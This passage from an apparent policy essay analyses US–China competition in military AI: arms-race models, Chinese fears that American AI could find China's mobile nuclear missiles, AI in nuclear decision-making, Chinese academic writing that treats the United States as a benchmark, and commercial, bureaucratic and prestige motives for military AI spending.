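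A failure of Larkspur would mostly harm people near the target and perhaps the owner's own troops, so it also would not be equally bad for both sides. A false warning from AI in a nuclear command system is closer to the shared disaster in the models, since either country could suffer the resulting war.

The models also assume that governments disclose their capabilities accurately. Governments can bluff or show only part of a capability, and even an honest government may overrate its own software.

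### China's fear for its nuclear missiles

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. China's deterrent depends on enough of those missiles surviving a first strike. The argument from Jervis and Fearon is strongest in situations like this one, where the worse case would be very damaging.

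Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could use AI to shorten nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The longer figure roughly matches the publicly known flight times of submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles. The 90-second figure is harder to explain. AI might analyse a radar warning that quickly, but if the figure covers the whole process, the president would have to understand the warning, consult and decide in that time. The researchers may have meant only part of the process, or assumed that a machine would do more of the deciding.

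The researchers could have drawn on secret intelligence, since the academy is the PLA's leading research institution, but China is unlikely to let them publish what its spies know about American nuclear command. The quotation gives no source for the figure, which more probably comes from American public writing or their own estimate. The figure is good evidence that people close to the PLA take the possibility seriously, but it reveals little about what American systems can do.

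American policy gives rivals little reassurance, since Trump may have cancelled the Biden administration's rule on keeping a human in nuclear decisions when he rescinded NSM-25. Several countries have given assurances that they will not hand launch decisions to AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

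Washington would struggle to calm this fear by publishing more. If its software could find mobile launchers, disclosure would confirm the threat and might show the PLA how to hide them. Beijing might suspect a trick if Washington disclosed that the software could not find them. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system. But they warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

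Chinese experts may also exaggerate the danger. A separate CSET study found that they tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes by citing outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared their concerns to the missile gap. But it measured the overestimate against public reporting, and secret American systems could be better than that reporting suggests. The outdated projections are stronger evidence of a mistake, because a reader can check them without knowing what is secret.

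China's nuclear arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, and AI cannot explain most of that growth. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, traces the scale of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Drawing on Chinese sources, he argues that Beijing had come to see the United States as its main adversary and feared that American missile defences and strikes on its launchers would leave it unable to retaliate. AI gives China a new reason for this older fear. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese analysts think American use of AI in nuclear command will lead China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at getting through defences.

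Zhang also writes that China stopped building warheads and producing the material for them in the 1980s, after its leaders judged that they could hit back at Soviet cities. The leaders needed to know that some of their own missiles would survive, but they did not need to know everything about Soviet forces. This suggests that a state can tolerate a lot of secrecy about a rival's forces if it trusts its own to survive.

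### America as benchmark and model

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese academic articles published between 1988 and 2022 whose titles contained the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military". Ninety of them mentioned the United States, which appeared more often than all other countries combined. Their writers used it as a benchmark for China's progress and as a model to copy, and mostly wanted China to catch up with it rather than overtake it.

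Chinese interest was slight until 2015 and then grew quickly. The study links this growth to several events outside China. In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep America's military lead through new technology. In early 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Later that year the White House published two papers on AI. The Chinese government issued its own national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts found it strikingly similar to the American papers.

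Hagel's speech, AlphaGo's matches and the White House papers were all public. The Chinese authors could see what America was doing, or at least what it announced, and many concluded that China had to hurry. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, a co-author of the most cited article in the sample, warned elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up. On this evidence, American openness probably did more than secrecy to start China's interest in military AI. Secrecy may matter more later, when it prevents Chinese analysts from discovering that an announced programme has stalled.

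The study cannot show that the American announcements caused the Chinese build-up. The main events happened within about two years of each other, and the sample never has more than 25 articles in a year, so their effects are hard to separate. Most of the authors worked at military institutes, universities and companies, and people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. A few disagreed, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that a hasty reform based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

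### How American officials assert a race

The 2026 American documents mostly assert that there is a race rather than argue for it, and Hegseth's public text cites no evidence about a rival. NSPM-11's order to collect intelligence on foreign AI suggests that officials want to know more than they do. If their evidence is in the classified annexes, Beijing can read the claim that there is a race but cannot see or correct the reasons for it.

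Politicians and executives have made broader claims about general AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission on China that recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the models' terms, Trump was describing a race with high decisiveness and high enmity, the conditions under which competitors cut the most corners. His claim can affect Chinese officials even if they do not believe it, as long as they think Washington does and will act on it.

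Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. They thought human-level AI was probably decades away, but many experts now expect it within ten years, so the hype about speed was better founded than they supposed. Fast progress does not prove that a small lead would decide a war, and neither do the American documents that mention winning.

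### Other reasons for the build-up

Some of the spending can be explained without secrecy or rivalry, and commercial progress explains much of its timing. AlphaGo impressed Chinese officers although it was a civilian program. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new models means that AI companies, rather than the PLA, largely set the Pentagon's schedule. An officer who has seen a commercial model summarise a hundred reports in a minute would probably want one even if China were not a rival.

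Bureaucratic interest is harder to separate from fear of a rival, because citing a rival helps justify a larger budget. In 2017, Wang Li wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" with the United States. Wang worked for CETC, which later became the biggest winner of the PLA contracts that CSET studied. Wang may have been sincere, but CETC stood to gain either way. The Pentagon and its suppliers benefit from similar warnings about China. Bureaucratic interest would be the more convincing explanation if budgets kept growing after intelligence showed that the rival had slowed down. Similarly, the influence of Soviet arms makers helps explain missiles that the Soviet forces had not asked for.

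Governments also want prestige. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a country can gain status by winning a technology race, and that the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. A state that mainly wanted prestige would favour visible displays, such as a drone swarm over a parade or a computer that beats a champion. Larkspur is a ranked list on an officer's screen and would impress few people, so a state that bought hundreds of copies would probably have another reason.
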